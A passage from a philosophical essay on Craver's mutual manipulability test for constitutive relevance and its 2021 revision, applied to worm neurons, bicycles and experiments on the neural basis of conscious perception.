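- CR1e (excitation): when an experimenter stimulates Φ, Ψout occurs;
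- CR2* (activation): when an experimenter brings about Ψin and Ψout follows, Φ occurs too;
- Matching: the activity in the inhibition and excitation experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the activation experiment, and the two cover overlapping ranges of values.

CR1i and CR1e divide up Craver's old bottom-up condition, and CR2* replaces the top-down one. In the roundworm, Ψin is a tap on the head, Ψout is the backward movement and Φ is the firing of the ALML neuron. Craver and colleagues use the worm to illustrate the logic of the test and do not report trials of their own. The experiments would go as follows:

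1. For CR1i, the experimenter silences ALML, taps the worm's head and checks whether the worm fails to back away, or backs away differently.
2. For CR1e, she passes current into ALML without touching the worm and checks whether it backs away.
3. For CR2*, she taps the head of an intact worm, records from ALML and checks that the neuron fires and the worm backs away.
4. For matching, she compares the firing she recorded with the firing she silenced and the firing she produced.

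None of these experiments would be enough alone. The recording doesn't show whether the firing affects the movement. Silencing ALML might stop the retreat even if the tap had no effect on the neuron, just as poisoning the worm would. Stimulating ALML shows that its firing can move the worm, but not that it does so after a tap. Together, the results suggest that the tap moves the worm at least partly by making ALML fire.

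In the recording experiment, the experimenter produced the tap, so a change in ALML is evidence that the tap affects ALML, but not of what ALML affects. Researchers often describe such experiments as merely correlational, which Craver and colleagues call a half-truth.

If ALMR, the matching neuron on the other side of the body, were enough for a normal retreat, ALML would not meet CR1i. ALML would meet it if the retreat became slower or shorter.

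### Why the experiments have to match

Excitotoxicity, the death of a neuron from overstimulation, shows why the matching condition is needed. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and making ALML fire fast enough can kill it. Brushing the worm can't kill ALML, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that brushing raises the rate to 40 spikes a second and the neuron dies only above 300. Both causal claims are true, but they concern different ranges of firing, so matching fails. Without the matching condition, someone could combine the two claims and wrongly conclude that faster firing lies between the brushing and the neuron's death.

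Strictly, the other conditions already exclude this case, because CR2* requires a trial in which the input leads to the output, and brushing never leads to the neuron's death. Matching matters more in another example from Craver and colleagues. A hair touches the worm's head, a neuron fires in rhythmic bursts and the worm retreats. An experimenter then makes the neuron fire steadily at 80 spikes a second, and the worm turns. She might describe the neuron as "activated" in both cases, but she has not tested what the bursts do.

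Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague. They do not have a general account of when two activities are of the same kind or how much their ranges must overlap.

### Causal betweenness

The four conditions are about evidence for constitutive relevance. Craver and colleagues also address what constitutive relevance *is*, a question Couch raised about the original test. They propose that it is *causal betweenness*, a relation among the input, the part's activity and the output. In their view, the experiments work because they detect this relation.

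The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had defined causal betweenness by probabilities in 1956. On his definition, roughly, an event B lies between A and C if:

P(C | B) > P(C | A)

P(C | A and B) = P(C | B)

In other words, B makes C more likely than A does, and once we know that B has happened, also knowing that A happened doesn't help us predict C. Wesley Salmon objected that some causal chains pass through unlikely steps. Suppose a footballer shoots from a spot where 30% of shots go in. The ball bounces off the referee's head. Only 5% of such shots go in, but this one does. The bounce comes between the shot and the goal even though it makes the goal less likely.

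Craver and colleagues therefore require a continuous process in which A contributes to producing B and B contributes to producing C. They leave open what counts as producing something, though they want it to include mechanisms that work by blocking or disconnecting things. They define betweenness only for particular events, such as one worm's retreat on one occasion, and leave kinds of event for later work.

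### What the test misses

Craver and colleagues present their test as sufficient but not necessary, and they say it misses constituents such as the bicycle's bottom bracket and the single kidney. In cycling, the input is pushing on the pedals and the output is moving forward. The spindle passes every experiment, since pedalling turns it and turning it directly would drive the bicycle. The bracket that holds the spindle passes only the inhibition experiment, since nobody can drive a bicycle by stimulating its bracket. Craver and colleagues say every known mechanism relies on stable structures of this kind. In the worm, for instance, the tap makes ALML fire but isn't the reason ALML exists.

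A single kidney fails the inhibition experiment, because the loss of one kidney would show only under heavy strain.

The bracket and the kidney caused trouble for Craver's original test because they gave the same results as two things he wanted to exclude, the heartbeat and the rise in blood flow during a mental task. Separating excitation from inhibition helps with one of these pairs:

| Part | Does inhibiting it change the output? | Does stimulating it produce the output? | Does the input change it? |
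|---|---|---|---|
| Spindle, in cycling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One kidney, in regulating plasma | No | Probably | Yes |
| Extra blood flow, in a mental task | No | No | Yes |
| Bottom bracket, in cycling | Yes | No | No |
| Heartbeat, in completing words | Yes | No | No |

Making one kidney excrete more water should change the plasma, at least until the other compensates, but widening the vessels in someone's brain would not make them do mental arithmetic. The bracket and the heartbeat still give the same results. In 2007, Craver held that background conditions such as the heartbeat were not constituents, even when the phenomenon depended on them. Baumgartner and Casini point out that counting the bracket as a constituent departs from that view.

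### Whether constitution has become causation

Baumgartner and Casini object that the 2021 test gives up what made the original interesting, which was Craver's attempt to describe a non-causal relation between wholes and parts. In the new version, the part's activity depends causally on the input, and the output depends causally on the part's activity. The test no longer involves the phenomenon itself, the worm's disposition to reverse when touched. Tapping the worm changes only the input, and changing the disposition would take something like rewiring the worm's brain, which the test doesn't require. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that constitutive explanation has become a kind of causal explanation. They credit Weinberger with a similar objection to Harinen's account in 2019, and say that Craver and colleagues do not answer it.

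The conclusion doesn't follow, because ALML's firing can cause the worm's backward movement and also be part of the whole process that runs from the tap to the movement. Similarly, a journey's midpoint depends on where the journey starts and ends, but it is a part of the journey and not a cause of it. Krickel also says that manipulability is causal but constitutive relevance is not. Baumgartner and Casini are right that all the evidence is now causal and that researchers already have methods for finding what lies between a cause and its effect, which experimenters may consider an advantage.

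Kistler's more specific complaint is that the test produces "flat" models. Both ALML's firing and the opening of channels in its membrane lie between the tap and the retreat. The channels' opening is part of the firing, but a chain of causes can't represent this, because its only links are causal. Kistler thinks the account leads to the paradoxical result that mechanisms have no levels, only chains of activities at some fundamental level. He adds that the account can't handle anything more complicated than a simple chain, but Craver and colleagues explicitly allow the process to branch and rejoin, and compare it to a rope of entwined fibres.

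They could answer the complaint about levels by applying the test again. If the phenomenon is ALML's own response, with the push on the neuron as input and its release of glutamate as output, the opening of the channels lies between the two. Kistler prefers to build the levels in two steps. Researchers first make a separate causal model for each candidate, such as one running from the tap through the channels to the retreat and another through the neuron's firing. They then merge the models, using what they know about each variable and about where and when things happen. The channels are in ALML's membrane and open while it fires, so the merged model represents their opening as part of the firing. Location matters less here than in Craver's test, because each candidate has already passed causal experiments.

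### Whether the test can exclude anything

A part that fails the 2021 test may still be a constituent, as the bracket and the kidney are supposed to be. Craver's 2007 wording did exclude parts that failed in both directions. Baumgartner and Casini point out that the new test excludes nothing, so it cannot show that an explanation has included something irrelevant. If the worm's reproductive organs failed all three experiments, a researcher still could not exclude them on that basis.

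Craver and colleagues have a partial answer. If constitutive relevance *is* causal betweenness, anything that does not lie between the input and the output is not a constituent, and researchers can use any good evidence to show that something does not lie there. They mention timing and anatomy as other sources of evidence. For example, if an organ becomes active only after the worm has finished backing away, its activity did not help produce the retreat. But researchers can exclude parts this way only if it is clear what "between" means, and Baumgartner and Casini argue that it isn't. They find three possible meanings in the 2021 paper and object to all of them.

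On the simplest reading, a part lies between input and output if it is on a *path* between them, meaning that the input makes some difference to the part and the part makes some difference to the output. The test is then sound but redundant. CR2* shows that the input affects the part, and either CR1i or CR1e shows that the part affects the output, so two experiments would be enough and matching would serve no purpose. This is a minor fault, because the test claims only to be sufficient. A more serious problem is that the input need not influence the output just because there is a path between them. Baumgartner and Casini borrow an example about a drug and hair growth. Suppose a drug lowers testosterone, and hair grows when testosterone falls below a certain level, but the drug never lowers it that far. There is then a path from the drug through testosterone to hair growth, yet the drug grows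 no hair. On the path reading, ALML's faster firing would also lie between the brushing and the neuron's death.

The *process* reading is closer to what Craver and colleagues say about production. It requires that, in at least one set of circumstances, the input brings about a value of Φ and that same value helps bring about the output. Matching seems designed to ensure this, but Baumgartner and Casini (2025) constructed a system that passes the whole test without meeting the requirement.

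### A part that passes but carries no influence

The system has two routes from input to output, one through Φ and one through another part, Ω. Each of these four variables is either on (1) or off (0). A background variable, Δ, takes one of three values, δ₁, δ₂ or δ₃, and neither the input nor the experimenter affects it. Three rules govern the system:

Ω = 1 if and only if Ψin = 1

Φ = 1 if and only if Δ = δ₁, or Δ = δ₃ and Ψin = 1

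Ψout = 1 if and only if (Δ = δ₁ and Ω = 1 and Φ = 1), or (Δ = δ₂ and Φ = 1), or (Δ = δ₃ and Ω = 1)

Suppose that each experiment happens to take place against a different background.

1. The inhibition experiment takes place in δ₁. The experimenter turns on the input, which turns on Ω. Φ is on already because of the background, so the output comes on. She then turns Φ off, and the output goes off. The system meets CR1i.
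2. The excitation experiment takes place in δ₂. She turns Φ on, and the output comes on. The system meets CR1e.
3. The activation experiment takes place in δ₃. She turns on the input, which turns on both Ω and Φ, and the output comes on. The system meets CR2*.
4. Φ takes the same two values, on and off, throughout, so the experiments match.

Φ has passed, but it never passes anything on from the input to the output:

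| Background | Does the input affect Φ? | Does Φ affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | No, Φ is always on | Yes, when the input is on |
| δ₂ | No, Φ is off unless someone turns it on | Yes |
| δ₃ | Yes | No, only Ω does |

No row has a yes in both columns. In δ₃, Φ does respond to the input, but it is a sterile effect, like Harinen's speedometer.

Baumgartner and Casini recommend a different experiment for such cases. The researcher keeps the background stable, blocks one route by holding its middle part fixed, and varies the input. If she holds Ω fixed, the input makes no difference to the output in any of the three backgrounds, but if she holds Φ off, the input still controls the output in δ₃. So on the process reading, Ω is a constituent and Φ is not.

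The example is valid, but it depends on changing the background between experiments. Craver and colleagues could require the same background in every experiment. Φ would then fail the test, provided that the activation experiment also included a control trial without the input. In δ₁, Φ would be on in the control trial too. In δ₂, turning on the input has no effect on Φ, and in δ₃, turning Φ off has no effect on the output. This seems a small repair in principle, but researchers often combine results from different laboratories and from animals in different states. If one group recorded from well-fed worms and another stimulated hungry ones, they might not know that they had changed the background.

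### Standing conditions

Neither the path reading nor the process reading seems to make the bracket a constituent, because pedalling does not change it. Baumgartner and Casini therefore consider a *modulation* reading, on which a constituent either lies on the route from input to output or modulates what happens along it. They compare the bracket to oxygen in a forest fire. A burning match starts a fire only if there is oxygen, but the match doesn't produce the oxygen:

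match → fire ← oxygen

The oxygen affects the fire without lying between the match and the fire, so calling it "causally between" them makes no sense.

Craver and colleagues argue that the bracket lies causally between pedalling and moving, because it is part of an event that happens between them. They add that a part may lie causally between a mechanism's inputs and outputs in more than one way. Baumgartner and Casini reply that being part of such an event puts the bracket between pedalling and moving in space and time, but not causally. The weight of the bicycle's frame also plays a part in those events, but pedalling does not cause the weight.

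If Craver and colleagues dropped the phrase "causally between" and added standing conditions to the list of constituents, then gravity, mild temperatures and oxygen would be constituents of almost everything that happens on Earth. They could add only the standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle, which would include the bracket and leave out gravity. But that would bring back the whole object S, which they had removed from the account because some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank, don't belong to any one object.

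Part of the difficulty comes from the choice of variable. Pedalling doesn't change the bracket's shape, but pushing harder on the pedals increases the force with which the bracket holds the spindle in place. Without that force, the spindle would slip and the bicycle would not move. If Φ stands for the force, then on the path reading the bracket lies between pedalling and moving, and gravity still doesn't. However, the road's grip on the tyre also increases with pedalling, and the bicycle would not move without that either. The road would then be a constituent of cycling, which some people will find harder to accept than the bracket being one.

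### Deciding where thinking ends

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether things outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. Defenders of extended cognition hold that they can, while opponents reply that such things only influence thinking. Several defenders have used Craver's test or its successor to try to settle this. According to Baumgartner and Casini, Gillett and colleagues (2022) contend that the revised test works in practice and can determine the boundaries of cognition, and urge both sides to use it. Smart (2022) applies the test to a wearable holographic device that people use when predicting the structure of proteins, and concludes that both the device and its holograms are part of the person's thinking.

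Baumgartner and Casini reply that the test is biased because it can only show that something is a part, so it could never support someone who says that a device is *not* part of a person's thinking. They are right that the test cannot settle the dispute by itself. A positive result could still be good evidence if the experimenters kept background conditions stable and ruled out other causal routes.

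*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* argues that the older test is inadequate for separating constituents of cognition from mere causal influences if it concerns dependence between levels at a single moment, and defends another interpretation. Treating cognition as a process avoids that problem, but researchers then have to choose where the process starts and stops. Craver and colleagues place the input and output outside the mechanism. If the phenomenon runs from receiving data about a protein to writing down a prediction, the hologram may lie between the two. If it starts when light from the hologram reaches the person's eyes, the hologram is part of the input and not a constituent. Every experiment on the device could give the same result whichever starting point researchers choose.

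## Applying the test to experiments on conscious perception

An experience has no visible output like a mimosa's closed leaf or a worm's backward movement, so researchers have to infer it from what people say and do. Mckilliam argues that they can still use mutual manipulability to find the parts of the brain that make up consciousness, and that they already do. He sets aside the dispute over ideal interventions on wholes. He needs only a *defeasible* guide, one whose results are good evidence unless something else undermines them.

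Mckilliam sorts the field's standard methods into Craver's two kinds of experiment. The top-down kind includes binocular rivalry, masking and anaesthesia. In binocular rivalry, researchers show a different picture to each eye, and the person sees first one picture and then the other. In masking, they flash one picture and then another so quickly that the person doesn't notice the first. Anaesthetics change whether the person is conscious at all. The bottom-up kind includes electrical stimulation and brain damage. Researchers don't cause the damage, but he still counts it as an intervention, because a part has changed and researchers can observe what follows.

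He thinks this two-way pattern also explains why scientists treat a picture of a face as only a cause of the experience of a face. Changing the picture changes the experience, but not the other way around.

### The face area during binocular rivalry

The fusiform face area is a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. In *Binocular rivalry and visual awareness in human extrastriate cortex*, Tong, Nakayama and colleagues (1998) showed people a face through one eye and a house through the other, and recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The pictures stayed the same, but when a person's experience switched from the house to the face, activity rose in the face area and fell in an area that responds to places. The reverse happened when it switched back. These changes were as large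 as those seen when the researchers actually alternated a face and a house.

The retina fails this top-down experiment because the images on it stay the same while the experience changes. This is a better reason to treat the retina as a source of input than its early place in the chain.

But rivalry may not involve an intervention on experience at all. In *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation*, Havlík, Hlinka and colleagues (2023) object that the experimenter manipulates what reaches the eyes and not the state of the brain, so the results remain largely correlational. They have a point, because nobody chooses when the face replaces the house, and the experimenter only observes the switch. Activity in the face area before the pictures appear also predicts which picture a person will see first, so the area may help to cause the switch.

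However, Tong and colleagues did control the pictures when they alternated them without rivalry. That part of the study shows that seeing a face makes the area more active, and the rivalry part shows that the image on the retina does not fully explain this activity. Together, the two parts come close to the activation experiment that Craver and colleagues require.

The same evidence also supports including other areas, such as V1, the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Polonsky, Blake and colleagues found in *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception* that activity in V1 also follows what people see during rivalry, at about 55% of the strength of its response to real changes in the image. Mckilliam reports that most individual neurons in V1 follow the image and not the experience. Both findings may be right, since the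 first comes from functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen across many cells. Bottom-up experiments also support including V1. People with damage to V1 say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field, and interfering with the signals that return to V1 from later areas disrupts vision.

V1 therefore passes the test in both directions, at least roughly, and so does the face area. Mckilliam distinguishes them by the kind of difference they make. V1 is more like a switch that determines whether areas such as the face area can affect experience, whereas the face area controls one particular aspect of experience. This seems right, but the distinction depends on how specific the effects are, not on mutual manipulability, which he calls "a relatively blunt instrument".

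### Damaging and stimulating the face area

Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after brain damage, a condition called prosopagnosia. The damage is usually on both sides of the brain or only on the right. It often extends beyond the fusiform gyrus, the fold of cortex that contains the face area, and may cut nearby nerve fibres. *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus* (Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues, 2014) reported a more precise experiment with ten epilepsy patients. Surgeons had placed electrodes on the surface of their brains to find the source of their seizures. Five patients had electrodes on the right side and five on the left, with 26 electrodes on the right fusiform gyrus and 30 on the left.

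The researchers first recorded from nine of the patients while they looked at faces and other images. The patients' only task was to press a key when a mark in the centre of the screen changed colour. Thirteen electrodes on the right and twelve on the left picked up stronger activity for faces than for anything else.

In the second part, the patients looked at real people and objects in the room while a doctor passed a brief current between two neighbouring electrodes. The doctor asked them to describe any change, without saying what to expect. Some trials were shams with no current. All five patients with electrodes on the right reported that faces changed. One told the doctor, "Your nose got saggy and went to the left," and another said, "It was almost like you were a cat." A third thought the doctor's face had become rounder but noticed no change in the rest of his body. No patient with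 electrodes on the left reported a change in facial features. Four of them saw lights, sparkles or changes in colour, and the fifth noticed nothing.

The right face area therefore passes the test in both directions. The left responds to faces about as selectively, but stimulating it did not distort how they looked. Recordings alone would have given the researchers no reason to treat the two sides differently. Craver's original wording leaves the left side's status undecided. Rangarajan and colleagues suggest that the left side may have taken on language-related functions, such as retrieving the name that goes with a face, and that they might have found an effect if they had asked patients to name people. The left face area could then be a constituent of naming faces but not of how faces look.

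The difference might have come from the patients rather than the hemispheres, since there were five patients on each side and none had electrodes on both. But *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports the same advantage for the right side in new patients. It also reports that sites towards the back of the fusiform gyrus mattered more than sites further forward, though the researchers had stimulated few forward sites.

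The experiments match less closely than the 2021 test requires. Sites where current distorted how faces looked were, on average, more selective for faces than sites where it did not. But the selectivity of a single site did not predict whether stimulating it would have an effect, and some of the effective sites were not selective at all. Raccah, Block and Fox note in their 2021 review of such experiments, *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?*, that it is unclear whether the current excites neurons, inhibits them or does some of each. It is therefore hard to tell whether an experiment that makes a nose appear to droop is an inhibition experiment or an excitation experiment. Two patients briefly saw faces that weren't there, one of them in a black spot on top of a television, which looks more like excitation. But no one has shown that the current reproduced the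 activity that occurs when a person sees a real face.

### Why the face area would not be conscious alone

Even with these reservations, there is good evidence that activity in the right face area makes a specific difference to how faces look to a person who is awake. This does not show that the activity would be enough by itself for an experience. All ten patients were awake before and after the current came on, and it changed what they were conscious of, not whether they were conscious. In *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, Fink treats predicting *when* a system is conscious and predicting *what* it is conscious of as separate tests of a proposed neural correlate. The face area has passed only the second kind of test.

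Another reason to doubt that the face area would be enough is that it can respond specifically to faces that people can't see. This happens, for example, when the two eyes receive the same image in opposite colours, which cancel each other out. Activity that represents a face can therefore occur with or without an experience of one, so something else must determine whether the person is conscious of the face.

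Chalmers's distinction between the core of a neural correlate and its background conditions is not much help in finding out what turns an unconscious representation into a conscious one. Mckilliam complains that it lumps everything outside the core together with the supply of oxygen and glucose, although that question is now the central one in the field. Some researchers think the representation has to be integrated with activity in and around the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Others think it has to be integrated with other sensory information at the back. An isolated face area would have neither kind of integration.

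### Parts that only help people report

A rat in a maze uses its motor cortex to move. Recording from the motor cortex while the rat finds its way shows plenty of activity, and damaging the motor cortex makes the rat do badly, so the motor cortex seems to pass the test as a constituent of spatial memory. Yet it may only turn what the rat remembers into movement, which is what the researcher measures. Mckilliam uses this example to introduce what he considers one of the main challenges in studying consciousness. When a person sees a face and says so, the causes may run like this:

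picture → experience → report

Some brain areas may be used between the experience and the report, to judge what the person saw, hold it in memory or choose the words. These areas would be more active when the person sees the face, because there is then something to report, and disabling them would change the answer. They would pass the test in both directions without contributing to the experience.

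The 2021 test can't exclude them either. If the input is the picture and the output is the spoken answer, these areas lie causally between the two, so the test correctly counts them as constituents of seeing *and reporting* a face. Researchers who want to study the experience alone need other evidence that an area's activity comes after the experience. Mckilliam recommends looking at how specific and systematic the effects are.

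This worry does little to weaken the evidence about the right face area. The patients could still describe clothes, bodies and the rest of the room while the current distorted a face, so the current had not simply disrupted their ability to report. The recordings came from a task about the colour of a mark, in which nobody had to say anything about faces. The same worry is harder to answer for the prefrontal cortex, because researchers generally agree that it is involved in attention, working memory and decisions, all of which people use when they report an experience.

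### Experiments without reports

A no-report design replaces the person's answer with another sign of what the person is experiencing. For instance, researchers can show the two eyes patterns that drift in different directions. The eyes tend to follow whichever pattern the person currently sees, so researchers can tell from eye movements when perception switches, without asking the person to press a button. They must first check the eye movements against people's reports, but they can then record the brain while people merely look.

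These designs remove the need to prepare and give an answer. If activity in an area disappears without the task, the area was probably involved in reporting. Activity that remains is harder to interpret, because people may think about what they see without being asked. Raccah and colleagues cite experiments, some requiring no report, in which activity in monkeys' prefrontal cortex tracked what the animals saw during rivalry. They add that this activity might reflect thinking or reasoning about the image.

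Recordings from inside people's skulls have not settled the matter. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* described early prefrontal activity when patients became aware of an image, and claimed that its task removed the confound of report. A reviewer whose comments appear with the article replied that it did not, and that several earlier studies had already found such activity. In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?*, Block notes that researchers in recent studies can work out high-level features of what a person sees from prefrontal activity, but not low-level ones. They can do this only for a moment, even when the person goes on seeing the same thing. If the experience continues after the prefrontal signal has gone, that signal can't be what sustains it. The prefrontal cortex might still help to start the experience, or might carry the information in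 a form that researchers can't yet read.

The largest recent study, a seven-year collaboration published in *Nature* in 2025, also had mixed results. It compared two leading theories of consciousness in 256 people. According to *CONSCIOUSNESS 9*, an unsigned summary of the study, the results pointed to a crucial role for visual areas at the back of the brain but also suggested that their connections with frontal regions are essential. More participants make such findings more reliable, but recordings of brain activity provide only the top-down half of the test.

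Studying sleep is another way to avoid reports during the recording. Mckilliam describes a study by Francesca Siclari and colleagues that compared dreaming with dreamless sleep. Dreaming was accompanied by more activity, mainly towards the back of the cortex. Because people are asleep in both cases, the comparison also controls for most of the abilities people have only when awake. Some researchers regard this kind of design as the cleanest way to find the neural basis of consciousness. Mckilliam thinks it excludes too much, because directing attention, planning and acting on one's surroundings are part of being in a conscious state such as wakefulness. He doubts that a treatment would be worth pursuing if it gave a patient rich perceptions but left the patient unable to plan, reason or hope.

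That is a good reason for doctors to study those abilities, but it is not a flaw in the dream study, which is about a different question. Having an experience and being able to do things with it are different phenomena, so by Glennan's Law they may have different mechanisms.

### The prefrontal cortex as a turbocharger

Researchers have mostly argued about whether the prefrontal cortex is *necessary* for consciousness. Boly, Massimini and colleagues, who compared the clinical and imaging evidence for the front and back of the cortex, are prominent among those who think consciousness can occur without the front. If they are right, the usual definition of a neural correlate excludes the prefrontal cortex.

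Mckilliam thinks it could be a constituent all the same. He compares it to a turbocharger, a compressor that runs on a car's exhaust and forces extra air into the engine. Plenty of cars don't have one, and those that do use it mostly at high engine speeds. But in a car that has a turbocharger, he gives three reasons for counting it as part of the mechanism that turns the wheels:

- pressing the accelerator changes what the turbocharger does, and disabling the turbocharger reduces the car's power and efficiency;
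- the turbocharger and the engine keep affecting each other, so it is neither an earlier cause, like the starter motor, nor a mere effect, like the rev counter;
- a model of the car that includes the turbocharger makes better predictions about what happens when the driver presses the accelerator.

Mckilliam is right that a constituent need not be necessary, as the kidneys show. But his second and third reasons are weak. A heater and the temperature of a room also keep affecting each other, though the temperature is not part of the heater. Knowing how steep the road is improves predictions about the car, but the road is not part of the engine. He adds that the turbocharger, unlike the oxygen in the atmosphere, is part of the car, but a similar distinction would not help with the brain, because all the disputed parts are inside the head.

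The rival tests disagree on the remaining reason, the first. The turbocharger lies between the accelerator and the speed of the wheels, so it should pass the 2021 test. But the No De-Coupling theory seems to exclude it, because the turbocharger affects the wheels only by changing how fuel burns in the engine, and a set that already includes the burning doesn't need the turbocharger. The same reasoning excluded the heartbeat from the mechanism for completing words.

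The comparison also depends on which phenomenon we are trying to explain. Disabling the turbocharger makes no difference when the engine is idling, but it reduces how much power the wheels can get, so we need to know which aspect of consciousness corresponds to power. Mckilliam's clearest case concerns *global states*, such as alert wakefulness, drunkenness and dreaming, which he defines partly by what a person in them can do. Damage to the prefrontal cortex often leaves people unable to pursue goals, so on this definition it changes their global state. But this result follows almost directly from including such abilities in the definition, and it tells us little about whether the prefrontal cortex contributes to what it is like to see a face.

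### Waking anaesthetised rats

A 2018 study of rats by Dinesh Pal and colleagues bears more directly on whether an animal is conscious at all. In this bottom-up experiment, Mckilliam reports, stimulating the prefrontal cortex through its receptors for acetylcholine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, could rouse rats from anaesthesia. For the top-down direction, he points out that prefrontal activity changes when people take psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), receive an anaesthetic or realise during a dream that they are dreaming.

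The top-down evidence has a weakness that he does not discuss. Psilocybin and anaesthetics travel through the whole brain, so they can act on the prefrontal cortex directly. A drug that changes both a person's state and their prefrontal activity may therefore have two separate effects, a problem that more targeted experiments could avoid. Lucid dreaming involves no drug, but lucid dreamers, unlike ordinary dreamers, know they are dreaming, and the change in prefrontal activity may reflect that knowledge.

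The results in rats fit a comparison with a starter motor as well as they fit the comparison with a turbocharger. A starter motor gets an engine going and does nothing once the engine is running. The prefrontal cortex might similarly help to wake the rest of the brain without being part of what makes up experience. Raccah and colleagues note that people who locate consciousness in sensory areas can accept that the prefrontal cortex controls arousal. To tell the difference, researchers could wake a rat by stimulating its prefrontal cortex, then silence the same tissue and see whether anything about the rat's conscious state changes. If nothing did, the starter motor would seem the better comparison.

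### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex in people

Two families of theories give the prefrontal cortex a central role in conscious perception. *Higher-order* theories hold that a perception becomes conscious when another part of the brain represents it again or keeps track of it. *Global workspace* theories hold that it becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex makes it available to the rest of the brain. Raccah and colleagues reason that if either view is correct, stimulating the prefrontal cortex while a patient looks at a doctor's face should change how the face looks, as stimulating the right face area does.

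Stimulating the prefrontal cortex hardly ever changes what a person experiences. In one study, doctors stimulated 1,537 sites across the cortex in 67 patients. Patients noticed an effect at up to about two thirds of the sites in regions devoted to a single sense or to movement, but the front of the prefrontal cortex had the lowest rate in the brain. Two other prefrontal regions gave more reliable results. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, caused smells, tastes, bodily sensations or emotions at 17% of 172 sites in 22 patients, but never a change in vision. Stimulating part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, gave two patients a strong feeling that they had to persevere against some coming difficulty. These regions may be constituents of certain emotional experiences, but neither result suggests that they make perceptions in general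 conscious.

The best counterexample is a patient whom Jean-Pierre Vignal and colleagues described in 2000. When they stimulated the lower right prefrontal cortex, the patient said that the doctor's face seemed to turn into other faces. But the patient had seen similar faces while looking at the doctor's lab coat, so this may have been a hallucination rather than a change in how the real face looked. Raccah and colleagues know of no other report that stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex altered what a patient was already seeing.

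The prefrontal cortex has so far given a mixed result for conscious vision, as the left face area did for the look of faces. Its activity tends to follow what people see, but changing that activity with a current rarely changes what they see. This is evidence against Mckilliam's conclusion if he means it to cover perception, but it does not refute him. Craver's bottom-up condition requires only one intervention on the area that changes what people see, and a current at one spot may be the wrong kind of intervention. Raccah and colleagues explain that prefrontal neurons probably represent information across wide circuits, which a local current might barely disturb. They would still expect stimulation to disturb perception at least sometimes if the theories were right.

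Patients might also miss small effects, especially if their minds were wandering. Raccah and colleagues therefore recommend stimulating the prefrontal cortex while patients perform carefully controlled tasks. Damage to the outer side of this region, and stimulation from outside the skull, have already impaired performance on such perceptual tasks. But a lower score could mean that a patient saw less or was worse at judging what they saw, so researchers would again have to separate the experience from the report.

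## Whether inhibition and stimulation can separate constituents from correlates

Activity in areas other than the prefrontal cortex might also come before or after an experience instead of helping to make it up. During binocular rivalry, activity in many parts of the brain changes with what a person sees, but not all of it necessarily makes up the experience. In *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, Miller (2014) calls the difficulty of telling which activity is constitutive the *correlation/constitution distinction problem*. He thinks it also affects the usual definition of an NCC, because the smallest set of activities sufficient for a conscious state may not be the set that constitutes the state.

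In 2012, Aru et al. and de Graaf et al. independently sorted the correlates of an experience into three similar kinds. *Prerequisites* lead up to the experience, *consequences* follow from it, and the *substrate* is what researchers want to find. Miller calls these upstream, downstream and constitutive activities, respectively.

Some correlates are easy to classify. An area that always becomes active well after an experience begins is probably downstream, and researchers may already know that another area only controls eye movements. Miller assumes that researchers have already used such evidence to classify what they can. His problem concerns the remaining activities, which closely track the conscious state and whose timing and function do not show whether they are constituents or mere correlates.

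### Taking blocks from a tower

Miller compares these activities to the blocks in a game of Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower one at a time until it falls. The tower stands as long as the person has a certain experience, and each block is one correlate of that experience. Blocks in the bottom third are upstream, those in the middle third are constituents, and those in the top third are downstream. The researcher can't see which blocks are which, so she can only remove blocks by silencing activities and see whether the tower falls.

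A simpler case with four populations of neurons shows what she could learn. All four are active whenever a person sees a face and silent otherwise. U is upstream and normally switches on A and B. A and B are the constituents, and either one alone is enough for the experience. D is downstream, and either A or B can switch it on.

picture → U → (A and B) → D

The experience occurs if and only if A or B is active. Suppose too that the researcher can always tell whether the person is having it. The results would be:

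| Experiment | U | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record while the person sees a face | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Silence this population while the person sees a face | Experience stops | Experience continues | Experience continues | Experience continues |
| Stimulate this population when there is no face | Experience occurs | Experience occurs | Experience occurs | No experience |

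Recording doesn't distinguish the four. Silencing them one at a time singles out U, which is not a constituent, and fails to distinguish A and B from D. Stimulation correctly separates A and B from D, but stimulating U also produces the experience, because U switches on A and B.

The researcher might silence several populations in turn, restoring each one only if the experience stops. If she silences D and then A, the experience continues. It stops when she also silences B, so she restores B. It stops again when she silences U, because nothing then switches B on, so she restores U. She is left with {U, B}. If she had silenced B before A, she would have been left with {U, A}. The true set is {A, B}, so whichever order she chooses, she counts U as a constituent when it is only a support, and she misses either A or B.

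Miller treats these two errors separately because including needed supports makes the set too large, while leaving out redundant constituents makes it too small. In the example, the researcher's set is the right size because the errors cancel out, but it has the wrong members.

Counting U as a constituent is arguably a fault of the method, not of the standard definition of an NCC. If B were active without U, the experience would still occur, so B is sufficient and the smallest sufficient set excludes U. The researcher kept U only because she had no other way to keep B active. Miller accepts that much depends on the conditions under which a set has to be sufficient, which Chalmers's definition leaves open. Chalmers was also wary of using brain damage to find an NCC, though temporary silencing would at least avoid permanently changing the brain's structure. The other error is harder to blame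 on the method, because even with perfect experiments, {A} and {B} are each a smallest sufficient set, and neither includes everything that makes up the experience in a normal brain.

The 2021 successor to Craver's test would not help here. With the picture as input and the experience as output, U passes every experiment, while A and B fail the inhibition experiment, as a single kidney does. U, like the areas that only help people report, belongs to the process the test covers but not to the experience.

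### Silencing everything and activating one part

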